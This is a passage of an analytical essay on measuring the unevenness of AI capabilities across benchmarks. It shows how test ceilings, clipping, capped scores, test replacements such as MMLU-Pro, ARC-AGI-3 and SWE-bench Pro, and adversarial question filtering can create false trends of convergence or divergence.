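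Comparing log-odds also requires that they rise equally steeply with ability on both tests. Ho and colleagues give each test its own slope, which is shallow when its tasks vary widely in difficulty. If the weak domain's test has half the slope of the strong domain's, a constant lead of 2 appears as 1.5 when average ability is 0 and as 3.5 when it is 4. If the tests differ only in difficulty, the measured lead is off by the same amount at every date, so the trend is still right, provided that neither test changes.

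### Why score gaps vanish in the long run

The eventual fall does not depend on the particular curve. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for two developers with unequal resources. One increases its spending on computing power every year, while the other spends a constant amount. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so their effective compute grows exponentially, but at different rates.

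Let P(C) be the score that a developer gets with effective compute C. The theorem requires that P is smooth, that it never falls as compute rises, and that it has an upper bound, as any percentage does. If both developers start with compute C₀, and theirs grows by factors of b and a per year with b > a > 1, then

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t increases.

Neither developer's score can fall or exceed the bound, so each approaches a limit. Both developers move up the same curve as their compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same limit. The gap between their scores therefore shrinks to zero, even though one developer's advantage in compute grows arbitrarily large.

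Fogelson and colleagues add that such gaps usually rise before they fall. They illustrate this with a trend from METR, a group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. Under their assumptions, the gap in success rates on tasks that take a person an hour peaks at about 34 points three and a half years after GPT-4's release, then falls to about 7 points after eight years. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. On some related measures with no upper bound, the richer developer's lead keeps growing.

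The theorem doesn't automatically apply to one model's domains. Two developers taking the same test share a curve and a limit, whereas a mathematics test and a coding test each have their own. In the long run, the gap between two domains approaches the difference between the two limits. For that difference to be zero:

- The same two tests must remain in use, without harder replacements.
- Progress in both domains must continue until each score reaches its effective ceiling. If the weak domain stalls at 60%, the gap stays.
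- The two effective ceilings must be equal.

The last condition often fails. If the ceilings are roughly 93.5% for MMLU and 83.6% for SWE-bench Verified, a perfect model would always score about ten points lower on coding. A ceiling can therefore create measured unevenness as well as hide it.

When the conditions hold, a shrinking score gap between two ageing tests is weak evidence that the abilities are converging, because the gap would also eventually shrink if the lead stayed constant or grew while both domains improved. Trends in the middle of both tests' ranges are more informative, because the three cases produce different scores there.

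### When full marks are enough

A ceiling can mean that there is nothing left to master, rather than that the test is defective. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't always bad, because models that saturate a valid test can be considered to have "solved" the task. If an accountant needs a system to add up columns of figures and it always does so correctly, further mathematical ability is of no use for that job. If a weaker skill later reaches the same standard, the two skills have really converged for the accountant's purposes.

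Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about chess. A cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so a stronger engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. Similarly, for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm may come from crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice reliably through a harmful procedure. A measure that stops at the threshold may then be the right one.

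The argument depends on the use, though, and a score near the ceiling may still be far from good enough. In the last row of the two-domain table, the scores are 99.3% and 95.3%. This 4-point difference is small for someone who needs one task done and checks the result. But if failures are independent, someone who needs twenty such tasks done in a row without a mistake has an 87% chance of success in the strong domain and a 38% chance in the weak one, a gap of almost 50 points.

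Errors in a test's answer key make mastery harder to establish, because a system that scores 95% may or may not still be making real mistakes. Anyone who claims convergence through mastery should specify the use and its acceptable failure rate, then check that both domains meet it. Even if they do, the lead in underlying ability could still be growing, so meeting that standard doesn't establish whether the models themselves are becoming more even.

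## Checking a published measure of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues apply their jaggedness index, which compares models with people, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and conclude that Gemini's capabilities are "becoming smoother". The example uses only two tests, so it's easy to check by hand how much of that result comes from a test ceiling.

### From scores to the index

The calculation has three steps.

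1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person.
2. Clip the z-scores at ±3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all the tasks. This is the index, J.

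J is 0 if the model is equally far above (or below) people on every task, and it cannot exceed 3. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores.

The mathematics score comes from AIME 2025, a 15-question American exam for school students who did well in an earlier contest. Morris and colleagues use a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. For visual reasoning, they use the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

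Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 on AIME gives (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, and its score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 gives (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. The gap between the two results is 3.01, so J is 1.50. The table shows the same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro and two imaginary models.

| Model | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 | z-scores | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 and −1.02 | 1.50 |
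| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 and 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Full marks in mathematics only | 15 | 75% | 2.50 and 0.47 | 1.01 |
| Full marks on both | 15 | 100% | 2.50 and 1.57 | 0.47 |

### Why J had to fall

A perfect AIME score counts as only 2.50 standard deviations, so with Gemini 3 Pro at 75% on ARC-AGI-1, no improvement in mathematics could have raised J above 1.01. At least 0.49 of the 0.60 drop in J was therefore unavoidable. The other 0.11 comes from the three quarters of a mark that Gemini 3 Pro lost on AIME.

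The visual reasoning score rose by 1.49 standard deviations, and J would have stayed at 1.50 only if the mathematics score had risen by the same amount, which is 5.2 marks. That would have taken Gemini from 13.20 to 18.4 on a test with a maximum of 15. Any ARC-AGI-1 score above about 53% would have lowered J, even with a perfect AIME score.

The last row of the table shows where J ends up once a model answers every question on both tests correctly. Any such model has a J of 0.47, whatever its underlying abilities, because J then depends only on how people scored.

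An analyst can run the same check on other published falls in spread by replacing the strong domain's later score with full marks (or with the effective ceiling, if someone has estimated it), leaving the other scores alone, and recalculating the spread. If the result is still below the earlier spread, the spread would have fallen no matter how much the strong domain had improved.

### The half of the claim that holds

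Morris and colleagues call their figures illustrative, say that they don't endorse these particular benchmarks, and leave measuring real models to later work. They attribute the fall in J to visual reasoning improving more than mathematics. The evidence for the first part of this explanation, that visual reasoning improved, is good.

Gemini's visual reasoning did improve a lot compared with people, from 23 points below the human average to 11 points above it. The average comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study that gave about 950 people recruited online a handful of puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. About a quarter dropped out before finishing, so *H-ARC* puts the true average between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done. Gemini 2.5 Pro is below that whole range and Gemini 3 Pro is above it.

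It is much harder to say whether mathematics improved less. VentureBeat reported at launch that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on AIME 2025 without tools (the 14.25 in the table) and 100% when it could run code. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems, it scored 23.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5%.

In log-odds, the gain is about 0.95 on AIME, 1.5 on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.1 on Apex. Visual reasoning therefore improved more than mathematics if AIME is the mathematics test, but less if Apex is. The Apex figure is very rough because a score of 0.5% is so close to zero. A unit of log-odds also may not represent the same amount of improvement on different tests. Still, the Apex result gives some reason to think Gemini's mathematics improved more than its 1.05-mark gain on AIME suggests.

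### Which people, and which standard deviation?

The index also depends on the human figures, and it seems to use the wrong standard deviation for ARC-AGI-1. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each of 400 puzzles. The 22.8 points are the standard deviation of those 400 shares, so they measure how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. A z-score requires a standard deviation that measures how much people differ in skill.

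The study allows only a rough guess at that. About 34% of the participants solved every puzzle they tried, and about 17% solved none. Those two groups alone imply a standard deviation across people of at least 33 points. But most people tried only five puzzles, so part of this variation is luck, and a longer test would give a lower figure. With 33 in place of 22.8, J falls from 1.35 to 0.98, a drop of 0.37 instead of 0.60.

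However, the fall is unavoidable whatever the standard deviation. Scores between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so Gemini's 34-point gain in visual reasoning is worth at least 0.68 standard deviations, whereas the 1.8 marks still available on AIME were worth only 0.51.

The human baselines for the two tests also come from different kinds of people. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME average as an expert one, whereas the ARC-AGI-1 participants were ordinary online workers. Both Gemini models would almost certainly score more than 3 standard deviations above the average for ordinary adults in mathematics. The clip would then set both mathematics scores to 3, and J would fall from 2.01 to 1.26 whether or not the models' mathematics had improved.

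### What clipping is for

Clipping keeps a single extreme task from dominating J. Suppose a model is 1 standard deviation above people on four tasks and 20 above them on a fifth, such as chess. J is 7.6 without clipping, nearly all of it from chess, and 0.8 with clipping. The problem is worse for tasks that no human can do at all, because the human standard deviation is zero and the z-score is infinite.

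Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the clip imposes a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling". They suggest tying it to a human standard such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1), and mention a scale based on medians as an alternative.

Clipping z-scores at 3 has no effect in the paper's own example, because a z-score of 3 would require more than the maximum score on either test: 16.7 marks out of 15 on AIME, or 133% on ARC-AGI-1. But a harder mathematics exam alone would not have kept J at 1.50. That required a mathematics z-score of 3.48, which the clip would have cut to 3, leaving J at 1.26.

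Over a longer period, the clip produces the same false convergence as a test's ceiling. If a model's true z-scores went from 3 and 1 to 10 and 3, the gap between them would grow from 2 standard deviations to 7, but J would fall from 1 to 0. The clipped measure may be fine for someone who only wants to know whether the model is far better than people at both tasks. For a trend, it would be better to report J at several clip levels, along with the number of tasks that reach the clip at each date.

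### A cap on every domain

Hendrycks and colleagues limit scores differently, by deliberately capping each of their ten domains at the adult standard. They divide each domain's ten points among narrower abilities, each with its own pass mark or cap.

- In arithmetic, more than 95% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, earns both available points, as long as the model hasn't memorised the answers.
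- In science, a model can prove itself in physics, chemistry or biology with the top mark in an American Advanced Placement exam. One subject earns one point and two earn two, but a third adds nothing.
- For induction, the evaluators use pattern puzzles from a human intelligence test, once in words and once in pictures. In each form, a model below the 50th percentile of people gets nothing, one from there up to the 90th gets one point, and one at or above the 90th gets two.

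These rules hide progress at both ends. A model that goes from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th on the pattern puzzles gains no points, and neither does one that goes from the 10th to the 49th.

Some of GPT-5's strengths are well above the level needed to earn the points for them. Khoja, a co-author of the ten-domain paper, and Hiscott write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that models know far more than any human and that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics. Yet GPT-5 gained only one point over GPT-4 for general knowledge and none for speed. It already has the speed points for reading, writing and calculating, so getting faster at those wouldn't raise its score. The speed points it lacks are for tasks such as reacting to a sound or moving a mouse pointer.

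The ten-domain score can also miss progress in weak domains. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, Khoja and Hiscott report 38.8% for GPT-4o, an intermediate model, and 59.7% for GPT-5. The score gives credit only for results above 90% on a version of this test, so the 21-point gain added nothing to it.

The standard deviation rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. The caps probably made this rise look smaller than it was by hiding gains in the strong domains, while the pass marks may have made it look larger. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

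The published scores also cover only one interval, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed no other models, although newer ones would surely do better on parts of the measure. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the visual puzzles. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. But adaptation can add at most one point out of 100 to a model's score.

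If someone does score newer models, the spread will eventually have to fall. For ten scores between 0 and 10 with an average of m, the standard deviation can't be more than

√(m(10 − m))

and it only gets that high if every domain has either zero or full marks. The limit is about 5.0 at GPT-5's total of 57. It drops to 3.0 at a total of 90 and 2.2 at 95, and at 100 it is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 in total but zero for long-term memory storage, which they call a form of amnesia. Such a system must have full marks in the other nine domains, so its standard deviation is exactly 3.0. By this measure it would be slightly more even than GPT-5, despite the zero.

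Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with a total above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Any such model would have a standard deviation below 2.2, lower than GPT-4's or GPT-5's. A forecast of high totals is therefore also a forecast that measured scores will converge, even if the model's mathematical ability by then far exceeds what the scale can measure.

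The cap does make sense for a definition of human-level ability, because without it superhuman mathematics could make up for any number of missing abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the total because, even with the cap, averaging lets exceptional strength in one domain hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

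Capped scores seem safer for tracking how many domains have reached the adult standard than for tracking a standard deviation. That number rose from none for GPT-4 to two for GPT-5.

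## Step three: separate the effect of replacing tests

Step two kept the same tests throughout. In practice, researchers respond to a ceiling by moving to a harder test, and measured spread can jump when they switch. An analyst can work out how much of a change in spread comes from the switch if some models took both tests.

### One harder test

In the two-domain model, the strong domain always leads by 2 units of ability, and both tests start with difficulty 0. At an average ability of 3, the scores are 98% and 88%, a gap of 10 points. Replacing only the strong domain's test with one that is 4 units harder lowers that domain's score to 50%. The gap becomes 38 points, and the stronger domain looks like the weaker one.

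With a test only 2.5 units harder, the strong domain scores 82% and the gap is 6 points. The order still flips, but someone who looked only at the size of the gap would report a slight convergence.

The order flips when the extra difficulty exceeds the lead, which is 2 units here. The gap shrinks if the replacement is up to about 2.7 units harder and grows if it is harder than that. Analysts seldom know the lead or the extra difficulty in advance, so even the direction of the jump is hard to predict.

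The table follows the same system as it improves, with a plus sign where the strong domain scores higher.

| Average ability | Weak domain | Strong domain, old test | Gap | Strong domain, test 4 units harder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 95.3% | +22 | 26.9% | −46 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 98.2% | +10 | 50.0% | −38 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 99.3% | +4 | 73.1% | −22 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.8% | +2 | 88.1% | −10 |

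The real lead is 2 units in every row. Someone who switches tests at ability 3 and ignores the signs will record gaps of 22, 38, 22 and 10 points, which look like a sudden divergence followed by a long convergence. Someone who never switches will record gaps of 22, 10, 4 and 2 points.

### Splitting the change in two

Suppose an analyst has measured spread with the old tests at an earlier date and with the new tests at a later one. The total change is the sum of two parts:

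- the change on the old tests, which is the later models' spread on the old tests minus the earlier models' spread on the same tests;
- the replacement effect, which is the later models' spread on the new tests minus their spread on the old ones.

The later models' spread on the old tests is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the sum is exact. It is also the number people most often fail to collect, because few run an old test once a new one is available.

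Between average abilities of 2 and 3, the measured gap in the example rises by 16 points, from 22 to 38. This is the sum of a −12 change on the old tests and a +28 replacement effect. Relative ability did not change, so the −12 comes from the ceiling and the +28 from the new test. Removing the replacement effect therefore leaves the trend on the old tests, which the ceiling still distorts, rather than the trend in the models' relative abilities.

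With only two domains, it's better to keep the gap's sign, because it shows the reversal. The gap then goes from +22 to −38, a change of −60, made up of −12 on the old tests and −48 from the replacement. Keeping the sign also makes the arithmetic easier. If only one domain's test changes, the replacement effect is that domain's new score minus its old one (50% minus 98%), because the other domain's score cancels out. For a standard deviation across many domains, the analyst has to recalculate the whole spread with each set of tests.

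The split also depends on the date the analyst assumes for the switch. If the earlier models also take the new test, the analyst can measure the replacement effect at the earlier date instead. In the example, again ignoring signs, the replacement effect is then +24 and the change on the new tests is −8. Both versions of the split add up to +16, and neither is more correct. A large difference between them means that the tests respond differently to the same progress.

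### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

By 2024, the best models' scores on MMLU, the 57-subject test from step one, had clustered in the high eighties. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a replacement, *MMLU-Pro*, with up to ten answer options instead of four, fewer easy or faulty questions, and more questions that need several steps of reasoning. They ran the same models on both tests. The last two columns are calculated from the models' scores.

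| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 16 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | 23 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 24 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | 27 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | 29 | 1.2 |

Switching to MMLU-Pro lowered the weakest model's score by almost twice as many points as the strongest model's. In log-odds, the drop was nearly the same for all five models, and it stays between 0.9 and 1.1 after a correction for guessing. So MMLU-Pro, much like the harder test in the two-domain model, added roughly the same difficulty for all five.

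These models are old, but they give a real example of the decomposition. Here MMLU is the test of broad knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the PhD-level science test, represents a second domain. Epoch AI gives GPT-4-Turbo 47% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o 49%. The gap between knowledge and science was therefore 39.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo using MMLU and 23.6 points for GPT-4o using MMLU-Pro. Anyone who switched tests between these two models, released about a month apart, would have reported that the gap narrowed by 16 points.

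On MMLU alone, the gap went from 39.5 to 39.7, so the replacement accounts for the whole fall. But on MMLU-Pro alone, the gap widened by about 7 points, from 16.7 to 23.6. The two orders therefore lead to different conclusions about whether there was a trend. MMLU-Pro is probably the better guide, since GPT-4o's MMLU score was only about five points below the effective ceiling. Part of the difference could still be noise, because a two-point change on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions means very little.

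The replacement also changed how scores compare across subjects. Wang and colleagues filtered out 60% of MMLU's business questions as too easy, but only 16% of its mathematics questions. In MMLU-Pro, 93% of the engineering questions were added from a website of science and engineering problems. GPT-4o scored 55% in engineering and 76% in mathematics, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the added questions. An analyst who compared subjects before and after the switch could easily mistake those low scores for a new weakness.

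### BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from sorting words to recognising sarcasm. By early 2025, the top models averaged more than 90%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task with a harder one of a similar kind. Comparing the two benchmarks is a good way to study spread across tasks, because the skills tested stay roughly the same while the difficulty changes.

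On the new set, OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 16% (picking the funniest caption for a cartoon) to 90% (counting objects in a long list). The standard deviation across its 23 scores is about 20 points. If a model's scores on the old tasks all lay between 80% and 100%, their standard deviation could be at most 10 points. So switching to the new set would at least double the measured spread for a model near the old ceiling.

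For a weak model, switching tests can instead shrink the gap between tasks. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports old-set scores for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. It scored 80% on putting English adjectives in their usual order and 4% on closing a sequence of brackets, a gap of 76 points. The new adjective task uses an invented variant of English, whose word order the model has to infer from examples. The new bracket task asks for the first mistake in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, scored 0.5% and 1% on these tasks, so the gap almost disappeared, with both scores near zero. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at ordering English adjectives, so most of the change must come from the tests. o3-mini scored higher on the new bracket task (55%) than on the new adjective task (32%).

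Some wide differences on the new set are also misleading, because the scores include correct guesses. On the causal reasoning task, o3-mini scored 54%, close to its average, but random answers would score 38%. Correcting for guessing reduces the 54% to 26%.

Replacing tests does not affect comparisons made within the new set. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, the score on a sarcasm task fell from 38.5% to 24%, while the score on counting objects rose from 6.5% to 90%. Both models took the same tests, so the choice of scale cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. Kazemi and colleagues found that o3-mini's gains over GPT-4o were largest in counting, planning and arithmetic, and smallest in humour, sarcasm, common sense and causation. This is fairly strong evidence that the move to reasoning models made some abilities diverge, at least between these two models.

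### ARC-AGI, three times over

The ARC-AGI puzzles are now in their third version. *Results*, the leaderboard run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, lists 2026 models on all three versions.

| Model and month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, October | 22.7% | 1.9% | – |
| Beam 1.0, October | 74.0% | 23.5% | – |
| Grok 4.7, September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
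| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Beam 1.0 scores about 50 points lower on the second version than on the first, while GPT-6.2 scores fewer than 3 points lower. Subtracting the same "difficulty adjustment" in points from every model's score would therefore be badly wrong for one or the other. Converting the scores to log-odds evens out the drops less than it did for MMLU. In log-odds, the drop is about 1.1 for GPT-6.2, 2.2 for Beam and 2.7 for Nemotron. One reason may be that the first version has a ceiling slightly below 100%. Ten entries on the leaderboard have exactly 98.5% on it, although their scores on the second version range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

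The effect of moving to ARC-AGI-3 is stranger because its direction depends on the model. In July 2026, the move would have lowered the visual reasoning score by 85 points using GPT-5.6. Less than eight weeks later, it raised the score by 5 points using GPT-6.

Part of this swing arises because the ARC-AGI-3 column mixes results from two test set-ups. In the standard one, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so its score would have fallen by 32 points in the move. Even within that set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score tripled when the testers let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

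In the two-domain model, a system can never do better on a harder test of the same ability, yet GPT-6.2 scores higher on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. Set-ups don't fully explain this, because ARC-AGI-3 also tests other abilities. The older puzzles show a few worked examples and ask for an answer. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore a small game without instructions, work out the goal and plan its moves, and the scoring takes into account how many actions it needs. An analyst should probably treat ARC-AGI-3 as the start of a new domain rather than a harder test in the old one. Otherwise, after the switch, the "visual reasoning" line in a profile will partly measure exploration and planning.

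### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the harder coding test in September, and OpenAI recommended it over SWE-bench Verified the following February. R&D World (2026) gives scores on both for four Anthropic models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.0%, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and 77.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. Replacing Verified with Pro therefore lowered these models' scores by 15 to 19 points.

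It's hard to say how much of this comes from Pro being more difficult. Models had seen some of Verified's solutions in training, while OpenAI found that such cases were much rarer on Pro. The part of the replacement effect that comes from losing memorized points therefore makes the score more accurate. However, Pro also has broken tasks, which distort the score by limiting even a very good model. The audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* implies an effective ceiling of 76% to 85%, so Mythos 5 may already have reached it.

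OpenAI reported that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026. An analyst who switched from Verified to Pro in February would have needed another replacement within half a year.

Coding scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, reported in September 2026 that the best score in Scale AI's standardised set-up was 61.5%, while the best score reported by a developer was 89.9%. The scores come from different models (Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 5.5), so the set-up is not the only cause of the 28-point gap. But the gap is larger than the entire drop in score from Verified to Pro, so an estimate of the replacement effect that takes one score from a developer and the other from Scale AI would be almost useless.

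### One model, four gaps

Claude Fable 5 has scores on two versions of the visual puzzles and two versions of the coding test, all from June 2026. An analyst measuring the gap between its visual reasoning and coding could choose any of four pairs of scores.

| | SWE-bench Verified (95.0%) | SWE-bench Pro (80.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1 (98.5%)** | Visual reasoning ahead by 3.5 points | Visual reasoning ahead by 18.5 points |
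| **ARC-AGI-2 (89.2%)** | Coding ahead by 5.8 points | Visual reasoning ahead by 9.2 points |

The model is the same in every cell. The analyst's choice of tests determines whether it appears better at visual puzzles or at coding, and by how much.

The order of replacement also matters. Suppose the analyst starts with the two older tests, replaces the coding test one year and the visual test the next, and the four scores stay the same throughout. The published gap would rise from 3.5 points to 18.5 and then fall to 9.2. Replacing the visual test first would put coding ahead for a year. Since the strongest domains tend to reach their ceilings first, replacements usually come one domain at a time, and each temporarily makes the domain with the new test look worse than the others.

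### Why not keep the old tests?

An analyst can avoid replacement effects by picking a portfolio of tests at the start and comparing every later model on exactly those tests. This works for a while. Epoch AI tracked five unchanged tests up to autumn 2025, and its scores give the best result on each test at two dates.

| Test | Best score by the end of 2024 | Best score by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
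| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77% | 87% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 62% | 85% |
| SimpleBench (common sense) | 42% | 62% |
| VPCT (physics in pictures) | 40% | 66% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 9% | 25% |

The standard deviation barely changed, going from 22.9 points to 22.3. The same five tests were used throughout, so no new test can have caused or hidden a trend. Most scores were also still far from the ceiling, which makes the result more informative. Over those nine months, the leading models improved on all five tests, but their scores did not become much more even in points. A different scale might give a different answer, and five tests is a small sample.

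If models keep improving, scores on a fixed portfolio of tests will eventually converge, as described in step two. Once every score on this list passes 90%, the standard deviation can't be more than 5 points. The measured spread will therefore have fallen by more than three quarters, whatever happens to the underlying abilities.

Results for old tests also become scarce. Kazemi and colleagues note that developers stopped reporting BIG-Bench Hard results once models passed 90%. OpenAI stopped publishing results for SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Akhtar and colleagues had to leave the original BIG-Bench out of their saturation study because its leaderboard was out of date. The tests that disappear tend to have the highest scores, so weak domains make up more of the remaining set. Dropping the two highest-scoring tests from Epoch AI's list reduces the September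 2025 standard deviation from 22.3 to 18.5, which again gives a false impression of convergence.

A workable compromise is to hold the portfolio fixed for one stretch at a time. The analyst compares spread only within a stretch, where the tests are identical, and ends the stretch when a test comes close to its ceiling. The next stretch starts with the new tests, and the chart shows a break between the two. The curve's flat ends can still distort trends within a stretch, but the analyst no longer counts the jump at the break as a change in the models.

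### How long the tests must overlap

The basic decomposition needs results from only one date, provided that the same model is tested on both versions under the same conditions. Sampling error is seldom the main concern. With 200 questions per test, the 48-point drop in the example has a standard error of less than 4 points. A bigger concern is that results from one model give the replacement effect for that model only, and the effect can change a lot within months, as it did for ARC-AGI-3.

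The most useful overlap is the period in which both tests can still measure something, say while both scores lie between 10% and 90%. On the curve from step two, a score stays below 90% until ability is 2.2 units above the test's difficulty, and it stays above 10% until ability is 2.2 units below. The two ranges therefore overlap by

4.4 − extra difficulty of the new test

units of ability. A test 2.5 units harder leaves a window of 1.9 units. A test 4 units harder leaves only 0.4, and if the jump is more than 4.4 units, no model can score in the useful range on both.

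Recent progress gives a rough idea of how many months that is. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, a gain of 3.0 in log-odds in about seven months. The rise on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% is a gain of 2.6 in eight months. At 0.3 to 0.4 log-odds units a month, the wider window lasts about four to six months and the narrower one about a month. These rates are only a guide to planning because memorised answers and broken tasks affect them. But a one-month window may close before any leading developer releases a model.

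ARC-AGI-3 had almost no window for the leading models. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and by September GPT-6 was almost at the ceiling. Smaller models can fill this gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% and 10.1%. The two tests must overlap in the range of ability they measure, but not necessarily at the time of the switch, so analysts can also run the new test on older models that the developer still offers. However, the replacement effect measured on a small model may not apply to a leading one, especially if the new test also requires a skill that only the leading model has.

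A sensible plan for an overlap would be:

- Start running the new test while the best model is still below about 90% of the old test's effective ceiling.
- Keep both tests going until at least three models of clearly different strength have scores between 10% and 90% on each. Two models can't show whether the replacement effect changes steadily with ability.
- Run the new test on the model from the start of the previous stretch, so that the decomposition can be done in both orders.
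- Use the same tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts for both tests wherever the format allows it.

Changing a test's set-up also counts as replacing the test, even if the questions stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models in the new set-up, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version onwards, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Without those reruns, any profile using these scores would have shown a jump in coding that month that had nothing to do with the models.

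If no model took both tests under comparable conditions, the replacement effect is unknown, and the analyst can only report the periods before and after the replacement separately. Joining them into one series requires a common scale for the old and new tests, which also depends on models that took both.

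## Step four: ask how the tests were chosen

The first three steps take the tests in a portfolio as given. But people chose those tests and wrote their questions, often after looking at what current models get wrong. These choices can make a profile look uneven even if every test is far from its ceiling and none has been replaced.

### Questions that models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very hard questions from step one, is a well-documented case. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they built it:

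1. Contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions with short answers that a program can check. A prize pool of $500,000 rewarded the best 550.
2. Leading models tried each question. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
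3. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the surviving questions and suggested changes.
4. Organisers and selected reviewers chose the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, and the public exam has 2,500 questions.

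The low scores at launch were therefore "partially by design", as Phan and colleagues put it. GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, mainly because models don't answer a question the same way every time. Grok 2 wasn't used in the filtering but scored only 3.0%, so questions that one group of models gets wrong seem to be hard for similar models too.

The two-domain model from step two shows how such a filter affects spread. Suppose test makers write draft questions of difficulty 0 in both domains and keep only those that the current system fails. A later system is 2 units better in both domains and still correctly answers every question the old one did. If the old system correctly answers a share p of the drafts and the new one a share q, the new system's score on the filtered test is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the old system's failures that the new one gets right.

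| | Strong domain | Weak domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, all drafts | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| New system, all drafts | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| Old system, filtered test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| New system, filtered test | 82% | 63% | 19 points |

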